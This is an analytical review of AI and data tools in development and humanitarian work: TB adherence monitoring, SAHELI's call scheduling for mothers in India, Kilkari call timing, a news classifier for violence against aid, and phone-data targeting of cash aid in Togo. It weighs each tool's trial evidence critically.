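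Even for patients who enrolled, the calls were an incomplete record. In *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB*, which covers the same Ugandan facilities, the median patient confirmed 58% of doses by phone. The figure rose to 99% once health workers added doses to the record by hand, so the system still relied heavily on staff.

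99DOTS may be worth having even if it cures no more people, because patients can take their pills at home, when it suits them, without somebody watching. Cattamanchi and colleagues conclude that it is a reasonable alternative for patients who have a phone and want to use it. The case for it would be stronger if the trial had shown that outcomes were no worse, but it did not quite do so, because a harm of seven points remained possible.

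Later trials in Ethiopia, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania and Ukraine tested electronic pillboxes and a version of 99DOTS in which patients confirm doses by text message. *Factors related to the utilization of digital adherence technologies in tuberculosis care* reports that preliminary results from Tanzania, for the two tools together, showed no difference in the risk of a poor outcome, such as death or dropping out of treatment.

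## Scheduling calls to mothers in India

Unlike the Los Angeles centres, ARMMAN, a charity in Mumbai, already had staff running the programme that the algorithm was supposed to improve. In 2013 it started mMitra, a free service that sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded health messages of a minute or two, timed to the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby. According to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line.

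Many of the mothers stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months. ARMMAN's health workers phone some of them to offer encouragement and answer questions, but in a typical week they can reach only a few hundred out of many thousands. The AI system SAHELI chose which women they should phone. Researchers at Google and Harvard started work on it with ARMMAN in spring 2020. ARMMAN began using it in April 2022, and by the time the project ended in summer 2025, it had served more than 350,000 mothers.

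### How SAHELI chose whom to call

ARMMAN first phoned the women most likely to drop out, using models it built with Google Research and the university IIT Madras, according to its *Innovation* page. But some of these women will drop out even if they are called, and others would come back without a call. SAHELI instead estimated how much difference a call would make to each woman.

The model classed each woman as "engaging" in a given week if she had listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" if she hadn't. For each of these two states, it used her chance of engaging the next week with a phone call and without one, which gave four probabilities per woman. It also included a limit on how many women the health workers could phone each week.

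Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem. The planner is like a gambler with many slot machines, or "bandits", and few coins. The bandits are restless because women start and stop listening even when nobody phones them. Finding the best plan for thousands of women is too hard for any computer, so SAHELI used a well-known shortcut called the Whittle index. It gives each woman a score, and the health workers phone those with the highest scores.

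Suppose neither Lata nor Meena listened this week, and a health worker has time to phone one of them. Without a call, each has a 10% chance of listening next week. A call would raise that to 60% for Lata and 40% for Meena. But after a week in which she listens, Lata has only a 50% chance of listening the next week, while Meena has a 90% chance. The table shows how many percentage points one call adds to each woman's chance of listening in later weeks.

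| Weeks after the call | Lata | Meena |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 |
| All later weeks together | 2 | 61 |
| Total, as extra weeks of listening | 0.83 | 1.5 |

The health worker should phone Meena. Suppose the planner earned a reward for not phoning a woman this week. Her Whittle index is the smallest reward that would make phoning her and not phoning her equally good choices. In this example, each woman's index is in the bottom row of the table, provided that a call does less for a woman who is already listening. SAHELI also gave later weeks less weight, which would lower both scores.

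At the start of each week, SAHELI sent its list to ARMMAN's database, and a mobile app divided the calls among the available health workers. Each woman received at most one call, because ARMMAN didn't want to pester women whose habits had not changed after the first.

### Training for decisions instead of predictions

Nobody knows these four chances for a real woman, so SAHELI estimated them with a neural network from what she told ARMMAN when she registered, including her age, education, income, language, number of children and whether she owned the phone. In the first version, the team trained the network to predict past listening as accurately as possible and then calculated the scores from its predictions.

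More accurate predictions don't always give a better call list. Suppose one network scores Lata at 1.2 and Meena at 1.1, and another scores them at 1.0 and 3.0. The first network is closer to the true scores overall, but it selects Lata for the call, which loses two thirds of a week of listening. The second is badly wrong about Meena's score but correctly selects her. Errors matter only if they change who gets a call.

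The later version therefore used decision-focused learning, which trains the network on the quality of the resulting call list. The team calculated scores from the network's predictions, worked out which women would get calls, and used past records to estimate how much women would have listened under that plan. It then adjusted the network to raise this estimate. The estimate is partly a guess, because health workers had chosen the past calls by some other rule and the records don't cover calls that nobody made.

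### Did more women keep listening?

The first trial ran for seven weeks with 23,003 women in three groups. Health workers made no calls to the first group, called women in the second in rotation, and called women in the third whom SAHELI's first version had selected. The team counted "engagement drops", the number of weeks in which a woman who was listening at the start was no longer listening, minus the number of weeks in which a woman who was not listening at the start had begun to listen.

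SAHELI's group had 32% fewer drops than the group without calls (p = 0.044) and 28% fewer than the rotation group (p = 0.098). The second comparison matters more for judging the algorithm, because ARMMAN would have been phoning women anyway. Verma and colleagues call it significant, but at a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. Calling in rotation prevented only 5% of drops (p = 0.74), so there is little evidence that untargeted calls helped much.

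The second trial compared the two versions of SAHELI on 9,000 women, split into three equal groups. Each version scheduled 300 calls a week for six weeks in one group, and the third group received no calls. The group without calls had 1,765 drops by the end. Compared with that group, the first version prevented 181 drops, or 10%, and the decision-focused version prevented 560, or about 31%.

The new version prevented 31% of drops in this trial and the first version 10%, but the first version had prevented 32% in the earlier trial. The trials involved different women and perhaps different numbers of calls, so the first version's two results need not agree. Still, they differ enough that some of the gap between the two versions could be luck, and Verma and colleagues give no p-value for that gap. The later trial also had no group called in rotation, so it didn't measure how much better the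 new version was than using no algorithm.

The benefit per call was modest too. The decision-focused group had about 1,800 scheduled calls, or about three for each extra week in which a woman listened to at least half a minute of a message. Lata and Meena, the invented women, would each have gained more from a single call. Some women may have kept listening after measurement ended, which would make the real benefit larger.

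### Did mothers do anything differently?

Listening is level 2 on the four levels of evaluation. The team tried twice to measure level 3, changed behaviour. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attempt, which involved 60,464 women who had registered in 2022. Health workers phoned about 12,000 of them, and a survey the following autumn covered health knowledge and habits. The final comparison covered 218 pairs of women. It included only those phoned women whose listening had risen relative to the others, which should have favoured the health workers' calls, but the researchers still did not find a significant difference.

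The second attempt, reported in *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), produced the results that Google publicised. It involved 34,453 women who registered between October and December 2023. The researchers randomly split each month's intake into two similar halves and ran the algorithm on both. Health workers phoned the women it chose in one half but not those it chose in the other. Months later, ARMMAN surveyed women from both groups of chosen women who had given birth since the calls.

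Tambe and Taneja's *Making every call count*, Google's account of the work, reports that women whom the algorithm prioritised were about 22% more likely to take iron supplements and 28% more likely to take calcium. These are relative increases, equivalent to gains of about five percentage points for iron and six for calcium. The published calcium scores give a relative increase of 25%, not 28%. The table shows these results alongside some others from the same survey.

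| Survey answer | Not phoned | Phoned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still takes calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still takes iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.99 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.78 |
| Can name the pill that prevents anaemia | 45.7% | 43.1% | 0.47 |
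| Has heard mMitra's calls regularly | 71.3% | 72.8% | 0.66 |

Dasgupta and colleagues call the first three results statistically significant, as do Verma and colleagues, but the iron result misses the usual 5% level. The other two meet it, but they come from a set of 22 questions. If the calls had no effect and the questions were independent, two or more questions would have p-values below 0.05 about 30% of the time.

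These figures also cover only the first two monthly intakes. The third intake, which included more than a third of the women, showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that women in that intake were already listening more, even without calls, so there was less to gain. That explanation may be right, but testing it would require a new trial.

The birth-weight result is odd for another reason. The team presents it as evidence that mothers who got calls knew their baby's weight better. But 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight, and the follow-up question counted an answer as correct if it was 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more. A mother who accurately reported 2.2 kg would have been marked wrong. The question therefore seems to measure how many babies were at or above the usual threshold for low birth weight. The result could mean that the calls led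 to heavier babies, which would be a much bigger finding than the one the team claims, or that the two groups were different to begin with.

There is a reason to suspect that they were. The table below shows how many women remained at each stage.

| Stage | Phoned | Not phoned |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Kept after the health worker's call | 3,469 | 4,495 |
| Gave birth after the call | 1,496 | 1,901 |
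| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

The researchers removed the 1,026 women who missed the health worker's call, because an unanswered call can't change anything. They couldn't identify and remove similar women from the other group, because nobody had phoned them. Women who answer calls may be better off, have easier access to a phone or take more interest in health advice, so the women left in the phoned group may already have had healthier habits.

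To correct for this, the researchers matched women who were phoned with others from the same intake who had almost the same Whittle index. Matching helps because the index reflects a woman's background and past listening. But the index measures how much a call should change her listening, and two women can have the same score for different reasons. Matching also doesn't guarantee that the other woman would have answered the call.

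As a rough calculation, suppose the calls had no effect and 30.6% of women who answer such calls take calcium anyway. About 23% of the women chosen for calls missed theirs. If 20% of women who miss calls take calcium, removing them from only one group would create a gap of about 2.4 percentage points, out of the observed 6.2. The removal would explain the whole gap only if about 4% of them took calcium, which is hard to believe. So it probably exaggerated the effect without creating all of it. Because the calcium result was barely significant at the 5% level, even a modest exaggeration is enough to leave it in doubt.

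The trial had strengths, such as interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in. But the women knew whether a health worker had phoned them, and all the answers were self-reported. A woman who remembers a friendly call from ARMMAN may be more likely to tell ARMMAN that she takes her tablets.

Nobody in the trial received calls scheduled by a person or a simple rotation, so even a clear result would have been evidence for phone calls, not for the algorithm. There is moderately good evidence that SAHELI kept more women listening, but weak evidence that it changed what they did.

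### What became of SAHELI

ARMMAN has not announced that it stopped using SAHELI, but mMitra, the service SAHELI was built for, has largely ended. ARMMAN's *Impact Report* (2025) for April to June 2024 already lists mMitra's 3 million women as reached "in previous years". Health workers made the last calls of the 34,453-woman trial in April 2024. The number of mothers served also seems to have stopped growing at about that time, since *Beyond Listenership* gives 350,000 as the total until 2024 and the 2026 account of the whole project gives the same figure. The team had expected to serve a million by the end of 2023.

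The most likely reason is that a bigger service replaced mMitra. The Indian health ministry has worked with ARMMAN since 2019 on Kilkari, its programme of recorded messages, and launched it in mMitra's home state of Maharashtra in February 2024. ARMMAN then turned mMitra into a hospital programme for high-risk pregnancies, known in Mumbai as MaMitra. The programme enrolled 24,450 women at 11 hospitals in its first year, according to ARMMAN's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026).

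The new programme has less need for SAHELI because it selects women for extra support by diagnosis, rather than by predicting who will stop listening. Hospital staff identify women with conditions such as anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes, and these women get more messages and follow-up.

ARMMAN's later reports fit this reading. The AI tool described in the innovation section of its *Quarterly Impact Report* (2025) for April to June 2025 is a chatbot for health workers. The next quarter's report mentions the work with Google DeepMind only as press coverage. The reports for October to December 2025 and January to March 2026 again describe chatbots, including one for mothers that had more than 6,500 users by March 2026 and does much the same job as the Kenyan text-message service covered in a later section.

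It is therefore probably impossible to say who maintains SAHELI now. Google's researchers gave their time for free, and ARMMAN writes in its annual report that the model was "transitioned to ARMMAN for further scale up". In a passage about an award in the same report, ARMMAN describes the model in the present tense, so some version may still run. None of these documents names anyone who hosts, retrains or monitors it. Tambe and Taneja write that ARMMAN has made the models open source, so another charity could adopt them.

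SAHELI did much better than the Los Angeles algorithm, since health workers used it in their ordinary work for about two years or more. It also ended differently, because ARMMAN in Mumbai controlled the data, employed the callers and decided to change mMitra itself. SAHELI was therefore locally owned in the most important respects, but it still stopped running because ARMMAN had good reasons to move on.

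### Call times in the national programme

Google and ARMMAN also tried to bring AI to Kilkari, which is far larger. More than 16 million women and children enrolled in the year to March 2025, according to ARMMAN's *Impact Report* (2025) for the quarter ending that month. Having staff phone even 1% of them would take 160,000 calls, so the team worked on choosing what time of day to send the recorded messages, which software could do alone.

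Kilkari sends 72 weekly messages and tries to deliver each one up to nine times over four days. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) reports that about 23% of women still don't get the message. The system automatically removes anyone who listens to less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks in a row. More than half of the women who enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022 were no longer enrolled within six months.

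The team's algorithm, a collaborative bandit, pools data across women because learning each woman's best time separately would take many failed calls. It assumes that a few common patterns explain most of the differences between women. If a new woman misses morning calls, and many others who miss them tend to answer in the evening, the algorithm tries her in the evening.

In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested the scheduling algorithm in two districts of Odisha. They randomly assigned women to the algorithm or to Kilkari's usual random call times, and analysed 6,490 women in the first group and 6,416 in the second. Both groups received calls at random times for three weeks. The algorithm then scheduled the first group's calls for two weeks, from 27 January to 9 February 2025. Women answered 46.3% of call attempts with the algorithm and 44.8% without it (p =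 0.0006).

The difference is 1.5 percentage points, but the algorithm's group was already half a point ahead before the algorithm started, so the real gain may be nearer one point. The p-value is also too low. It is about what one would get by treating the roughly 50,000 call attempts as independent, although many went to the same women.

Tambe and Taneja describe the result as an improvement of "up to 12%" for certain time slots. That figure comes from one of the seven slots, in which women answered 36.0% of calls with the algorithm and 32.2% without it. It also leaves out the women with the highest and lowest answer rates, most of whom had answered every call or none. Across all slots and all women, the relative improvement was about 3%.

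A gain of 3% could still be worthwhile in a programme of this size, because it needs no extra staff. To get 1,000 answered calls, Kilkari would have to make about 2,160 attempts instead of 2,230. A two-week trial is too short to show whether women would also stay enrolled for longer.

The pilot seems to have gone no further. ARMMAN described it in early 2025 as the second phase of the project, and its quarterly reports up to March 2026 don't mention a third. In August 2026, ARMMAN still said on its *mMitra* page that it would introduce AI models for Kilkari once the health ministry approved them. That statement may be out of date, because the same page lists MaMitra in 11 Mumbai hospitals, but it was in 38 health facilities by March.

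Kilkari belongs to the government, so neither ARMMAN nor Google can decide to adopt the new timing. Technical capacity doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since ARMMAN's own team ran the infrastructure for the pilot, while Google's researchers advised on the algorithm and helped to analyse the results. The case for the new timing may also be weakening a little, because by the end of 2025 more than 330,000 people were receiving Kilkari through WhatsApp, where they can open a message whenever they like.

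## Sorting news of violence against aid work

A much smaller tool than SAHELI has a better public record of its maintenance. Insecurity Insight, a Geneva-based association, tracks violence that affects aid, health care, education and food supply in conflict zones. In an interview with the Centre for Humanitarian Data, it said its core audience is the security managers who decide each day where an aid agency's staff can go.

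Insecurity Insight gets much of its information from news articles, and in 2023 it became a partner in a programme run by Dataminr, a New York company that sells real-time alerts drawn from public data. Dataminr's researchers built it a new classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to find relevant articles. Insecurity Insight already had a simpler classifier, which picked out English articles for staff to check and summarise, although Dataminr's later case study described the earlier process as manual. According to Insecurity Insight's *Digital Innovation* page, its ideas for such software had won a prize in 2015 at a hackathon at CERN, the physics laboratory. Dataminr was therefore replacing one part of a working system, and, as with 99DOTS, the people who would use the new tool were already doing the job.

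The new system added French and Arabic articles, a category for attacks on food supply, and a far larger news source, the open database GDELT. Seven experts from Insecurity Insight labelled articles to train the system, and these articles became a public dataset, *HumVI* (2024).

Most of what follows comes from *Operationalizing AI for Good*, which six Dataminr researchers wrote about their own work. Insecurity Insight had very few engineers and could not take on new hosting costs, so the classifier had to fit on its existing servers. The main server had four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop. A smaller one with half a gigabyte of memory collected the articles on a schedule. The researchers compared three small language models that could run on these servers and chose XLM-RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. One copy labels each article as relevant or irrelevant,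 and another assigns it to categories such as health or education.

### Choosing how much to miss

Suppose 100 relevant articles appear in a week, and a classifier flags 50 articles, of which 40 are relevant. Its precision, the share of flagged articles that are relevant, is 80%. Its recall, the share of relevant articles that it flags, is 40%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.53 here. If either precision or recall is very low, F1 is close to zero.

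The relevance model gives each article a score between 0 and 1, and staff see only the articles above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. On articles set aside for testing, F1 was between 0.81 and 0.83 in the three languages.

These articles were a few months old, and nobody knew how the model would handle current news or how much work it would create. So the researchers ran it alongside the old system for two weeks. They then used labels for 1,000 of the new GDELT articles, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, to estimate how different thresholds would affect the staff. The table shows the estimates for English. The last column is the number of articles to review multiplied by the precision.

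| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Articles to review each week | Of which relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.184 | 85% | 79% | 951 | about 750 |
| 0.646 | 79% | 80% | 803 | about 640 |
| 0.943 | 53% | 85% | 484 | about 410 |
| 0.951 (chosen) | 41% | 90% | 367 | about 330 |

Insecurity Insight first asked for a recall of at least 85%, to miss as few relevant articles as possible, but that would have meant reviewing 951 English articles a week instead of 46. It settled for the highest threshold, which still meant eight times as much reading as before and would miss nearly 500 relevant articles a week.

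The lowest threshold would have given Insecurity Insight 584 more articles a week than the one it chose, and about 415 of them (71%) would have been relevant. The old system's precision was only about 80%. But Insecurity Insight didn't have enough people to read the extra articles, which F1 doesn't take into account. F1 was 0.82 at the threshold Insecurity Insight first wanted and 0.56 at the one it chose, so a team that simply maximised F1 would have sent the staff more articles than they could read.

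There were fewer articles in French and Arabic, so the researchers accepted lower precision in those languages, about 62% for French and 80% for Arabic. Recall was still only just above 40% in both.

The scores also cluster near the top. Raising the threshold from 0.943 to 0.951 cuts recall in English from 53% to 41%, so a slight shift in the model's scores could greatly change what staff see, even with the same settings.

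### Four months later

The researchers compared the live system's performance four months after launch with the old system's performance in 2024. All figures are in articles per week.

| | Flagged by the classifier | Reviewed by staff | Confirmed as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system (English only) | 54 | 54 | 43 |
| New system, English | 326 | 142 | 131 |
| New system, French | 41 | 11 | 9 |
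| New system, Arabic | 129 | 17 | 14 |
| New system, total | 496 | 171 | 154 |

Staff reviewed 3.2 times as many articles and confirmed 3.6 times as many relevant ones. The extra reading was worthwhile, since they reviewed 117 more articles and confirmed 111 more relevant ones.

The table also implies that staff reviewed only about a third of the articles the classifier flagged, and only 13% of the Arabic ones. Some of the rest may have repeated stories they had already seen. If there was as much relevant English news as during the two-week test, staff confirmed about one in six of the relevant English articles. Several articles often report the same attack, so staff probably missed a smaller share of attacks than of articles. The paper gives French and Arabic articles as 42% of the "baseline volume", meaning the old system's 54 articles, but they made up 15% of the new system's confirmed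 articles.

Most of the improvement probably came from collecting more news, about 10,550 articles a week instead of 450. The two-week test suggested that, at the chosen threshold, the new model would flag 27 articles a week from the old sources, fewer than the old system did, and 340 from GDELT. It is unclear how much the better model added, because nobody reports running the old classifier on GDELT's English articles. The new model was necessary for French and Arabic, which the old one could not handle.

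Dataminr (2024) announced in a press release that the tool had increased relevant events 20-fold, to about 925 a week, much more than the measured figure of 154 articles. The announced number is close to the estimate of 951 articles a week, also a 20-fold increase, for the threshold that Insecurity Insight had turned down.

### The category that failed

The same press release described the tool as a way to find attacks on food systems, the project's original purpose. When Dataminr announced the partnership, it promised to identify such attacks automatically so that aid groups could "know sooner and act faster".

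The food category worked worst. The researchers expected to find eight times as many food-related articles, but the number rose only from one a week to three. For English articles, the category's F1 fell from 0.679 in testing to 0.014 in live use. In French and Arabic, staff gave no articles the food label, so the category could not be scored.

The appendix to *Operationalizing AI for Good* gives three possible explanations. The news might have changed, few food-related attacks might have happened in those months, or staff might have labelled the articles inconsistently. The researchers looked at articles that the model had given a high food score and found that many labels were missing. The written guidance for staff had been unclear, and nobody had checked that staff applied it consistently.

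The 0.014 therefore partly reflects the labelling. If a classifier correctly tags 20 articles as food-related and staff tick the food box on only one of them, its precision will appear to be 5% and its F1 about 0.10, though it made no mistakes. The model may still have performed poorly on food, but the live labels can't show whether it did.

Bad labels can also do lasting damage, because models are retrained on them. A model retrained on these articles would learn that attacks on markets and farms mostly don't count as food-related. Experts have to spend time correcting the labels first.

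Scores for the other categories mostly did not fall. In English, F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.76 for health and from 0.71 to 0.91 for protection, which covers harm to civilians. The main exception was aid security in Arabic, where F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.36. So few Arabic articles were reviewed each week that chance could explain part of the drop.

### Drift, and what upkeep involves

The researchers tracked the relevance model's precision from November 2024 to February 2025 and took a drop in all three languages in the final month as a sign of drift. One month is weak evidence, especially for French, which had only about 11 reviewed articles a week, but a drop in all three languages at once is less likely to be chance. The food category is a reason to think that the staff may have changed how they labelled articles, rather than the news itself changing.

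Precision is also easier to monitor than recall. Staff review articles the classifier flags, so they would see precision fall in their ordinary work. Nobody routinely reads the roughly 10,000 articles a week that it rejects, so recall could halve without anyone noticing. Checking recall would mean regularly reading a random sample of rejected articles, most of them irrelevant, which is hard to justify to people who already can't read everything the classifier flags.

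Dataminr responded to the drop by giving Insecurity Insight a procedure for monitoring the model and instructions for retraining it on newly labelled articles. This is more than most teams leave behind. But to retrain the model, experts must label new articles consistently, and an engineer must run the training and install the result. Someone must also choose new thresholds for three languages, because the new model's scores will differ from the old one's. Choosing them the first time took two weeks of parallel running and 1,000 labelled articles. Neither organisation seems to have published a precision figure for any month after February 2025, or to have said whether anyone has retrained the model.

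### Whether the tool is still in use

The tool is probably still in use. The best evidence is *Care in the Crosshairs* (May 2026), the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's annual report on attacks on health care, which uses Insecurity Insight's data. The method it describes matches Dataminr's system. One classifier selects relevant articles in English, French and Arabic, a second sorts them into the same five categories, and trained staff make every decision about which incidents to include. Dataminr announced its next set of partners in December 2024, so the tool has outlasted its time as the company's current project.

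Insecurity Insight runs the tool on its own servers and decides what goes into its reports, so control has passed to the partner organisation, but its income is less secure. Its *Institutional donors* page lists mainly grants for particular projects, many with an end date. An EU grant for work on conflict and hunger ended in 2024, around when the food category went live. The USAID grant for tracking threats to aid workers was due to end in 2026. British funding for the research programme that supports the data on health care was due to end the same year (Fast, 2025, *Attacking Health*). Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report 2025* (2025) found that organisations supplying data on such incidents were facing severe funding cuts.

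A loss of funding would leave fewer people to review and label articles, but it would probably not shut down the server, which costs little. Insecurity Insight was at least still publishing in the summer of 2026, when its home page carried news briefs covering events up to 21 July.

### What aid agencies did with it

No published study seems to have measured whether the tool changed what any aid agency did. The available evidence comes from Dataminr's case study, in which Christina Wille, Insecurity Insight's director, says that agencies working on hunger consider the data vital and that the UN uses Insecurity Insight's figures on sexual violence in conflict.

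Wille's most specific example is Protect Aid Workers, which gives money and legal help to aid workers in danger. It uses the data to find local organisations that have been attacked and may not know that such help exists. An extra article in Arabic could plausibly help someone this way. But Wille was speaking in her supplier's promotional material, and she doesn't say how many organisations got help this way.

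The incident counts don't settle the matter either. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition says that better online search, developed with free help from technology companies, "is likely to have contributed to better coverage". The case for wider coverage is strong. Researchers found that Insecurity Insight's and the World Health Organization's lists of attacks on health care in 2017 were about the same length but had only 12.9% of incidents in common, so each must have missed many.

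Insecurity Insight has since recorded far more incidents than the WHO, but much of that lead predates the new tool. The lead grew from 460 incidents in 2020 to 1,981 in 2024, then shrank to 1,161 in 2025, the first full year with the new classifier. The coalition attributes the fall in its total mainly to the ceasefire in Gaza, and it will add more incidents for 2025 as evidence emerges. The lead is therefore weak evidence for or against the classifier. Better search also makes the yearly totals harder to compare, because some of any increase may come from finding more of the violence.

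Insecurity Insight could run a modest test without withholding warnings from anybody. Some attacks appear only in French or Arabic articles, which the old classifier could not have found. Insecurity Insight could mark these attacks in its database and ask Protect Aid Workers how many of them led it to an organisation that it then helped.

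## Targeting emergency cash in Togo

In Togo, a model directly helped determine who received money, whereas Insecurity Insight's classifier affects people in need only through decisions that others make later. The government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched the cash programme Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language) on 8 April 2020, a month after the country's first case of Covid-19. People applied by dialling a short code on any mobile phone. The government paid recipients by mobile money, which is held in an account tied to a phone number and can be withdrawn as cash from a local agent.

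Novissi first paid informal workers, such as tailors, hairdressers and market sellers, who had lost income in the lockdown around Lomé, the capital. The government had no register of household incomes, but its voter register, updated in late 2019, listed people's occupations and home areas. In autumn 2020 the government wanted to reach the rural poor, with money from GiveDirectly, a US charity that gives cash to poor people. Researchers from Berkeley, Northwestern and Mannheim universities proposed using machine learning to identify recipients.

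The phase of Novissi that used machine learning to choose individuals paid 138,589 people, about 15% of the program's 920,000 recipients. The others qualified by occupation or home area. Accounts of Novissi tend to merge the two phases. *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* (Cheney, 2023), for example, describes the program's use of machine learning and then gives the combined total.

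### From satellite images to a payment

The researchers started with a map that estimates the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. The map came from a model trained on household surveys to predict wealth from satellite images and other map data, such as roads and night-time lights. The researchers averaged the estimates within each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts, giving more weight to squares with more people. The government chose the 100 poorest cantons and later added the next 100.

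The researchers then measured how poor a sample of people in those cantons were. Recording everything a household consumes takes hours, so in September 2020 interviewers asked people by phone about a few things that correlate with consumption, including their assets, schooling and number of children. The researchers combined the answers into an estimate of daily consumption, using weights from a 2018–19 in-person household survey. Economists call this a proxy means test. The phone survey produced 8,915 usable responses.

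Togo's two mobile operators gave the researchers records of who had called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, but not the content. From these records, the researchers calculated roughly a thousand measures for each subscriber, such as the number of contacts, the use of mobile data and the places where calls began. They trained a model on the survey respondents to predict consumption from these measures, and applied it to all 5.83 million active phone numbers. Location was the most useful information. Predictions based on location alone had a correlation of 0.35 with the proxy means test in the rural survey, compared with 0.41 for predictions based on all the measures.

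*Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme used the researchers' predictions. Lawson was the minister in charge of the programme. The researchers gave the government a list of about 750,000 phone numbers whose owners they predicted to live on $1.25 a day or less. When somebody applied, Novissi's software checked that they were on the voter register, came from an eligible canton and were using a number on the list. Anyone who passed received the first payment within minutes. Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months.

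### How many poor people the model missed

Suppose a rural area has 100 households and the programme can pay 29 of them, the share that GiveDirectly's money covered. A perfect method would pay the 29 poorest. The phone method would pay 14 of those and 15 better-off households. The other 15 of the poorest 29 would get nothing. These are exclusion errors, and the exclusion error rate is 15 out of 29, or 52%. A lottery would reach about eight of the 29, and paying everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) would reach about 11.

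The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed. The numbers come from *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), in which the researchers who had designed the method evaluated it. They used the phone survey to simulate the rural programme, and the 2018–19 home survey to simulate a hypothetical nationwide programme.

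| Who gets the money | Rural programme | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the phone model ranks as poorest | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Winners of a lottery | 70% | 71% |
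| Households with the fewest assets | 70% | 46% |
| Households that score poorest on a ten-question card | no data | 40% |
| Households that score poorest on a proxy means test | no data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone model beat every method available to the government at the time. Its gain over paying everyone in the poorest prefectures was eight percentage points, which meant reaching two to three more of the 29 poorest households. In the national simulation, it beat the geographic methods by only two to five points and did slightly worse than paying only farm workers. The methods in the last three rows all did better than the phone model nationally, but they needed a household register that Togo didn't have. The result for the proxy means test is probably too good, because the researchers calibrated and tested it on the same survey, and such tests lose accuracy over time.

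The rural figures also have a weakness. The simulation uses the proxy means test as its measure of "true" poverty, but the test explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. It also includes a household's prefecture as an input, which Aiken and colleagues point out makes paying whole prefectures look more accurate than it is. The same is probably true of the phone model, which relied heavily on location.

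Despite an exclusion error rate of 53%, most of the misdirected payments probably went to poor people, because 53% of people in the rural survey were below an extreme poverty line of $1.43 a day and 76% were below $1.90. But the budget was too small to cover everyone in extreme poverty. On the same figures, 53 of the 100 households in the example would be extremely poor, and there was money for 29, so even perfect targeting would have left out 24 extremely poor households.

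The model was only one of the obstacles to receiving the cash. Aiken and colleagues estimate that roughly 40% of the people in eligible cantons tried to register. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. The program may therefore have missed as many poor people because they didn't apply as because the model excluded them, though the two groups overlap.

### What the cash did for people

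Better targeting matters only if money does more good for poorer people. Aiken and colleagues assumed that it does, using a standard formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on half as much money. By this measure, phone targeting did the most good in the rural programme but only tied with the geographic methods in the national simulation. These gains are calculated, and nobody observed them.

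*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that measured the effect of the cash. It covered 49,083 people whom the programme had found eligible. The trial assigned 27,673 of them to receive monthly payments straight away. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021, without knowing beforehand that they would. Interviewers phoned people from both groups in May 2021 and obtained 9,511 usable responses.

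Recipients scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on food security and 0.07 higher on mental health. An effect of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of the comparison group. Recipients also rated their economic status slightly higher (0.04, p = 0.074). The payments had no significant effect on work, access to health care or household finances. The effects are small, but so were the payments, and trials of other pandemic cash programmes found effects of a similar size.

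The result is fairly solid by the standards of this field. The sample was large, the researchers had registered their outcomes in advance, and the interviewers did not know who had been paid. The comparison group had applied for money and heard nothing for months, which could have lowered their mood and biased the result. The trial also could not measure lasting effects, because everyone in the comparison group started receiving payments in June.

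This is level 4 evidence for the cash but not for the algorithm. The model had selected everyone in both groups, so the trial could not show whether the same money would have done less good if recipients had been chosen by canton or by lottery. The researchers found little sign that poorer recipients gained more than others, but everyone in the trial was poor, so this was a weak test.

### Whether phone records could show the effect

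If phone records can be used to identify who is poor, they might also be used to measure whether aid is working, which would save the cost of a survey. The researchers tested this in the same trial by training models to predict each survey outcome from phone records, then comparing the predictions for people who had been paid and people who had not.

The models mostly missed the effect. A model trained on the survey from before the payments estimated an effect on food security of −0.003 standard deviations. A model trained on the later survey detected a small gain in mental health (0.028, p = 0.053) but none in food security. According to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, the cash led recipients to make more calls, have more contacts and be active on their phones on more days. But these changes were weak indicators of whether they had enough to eat.

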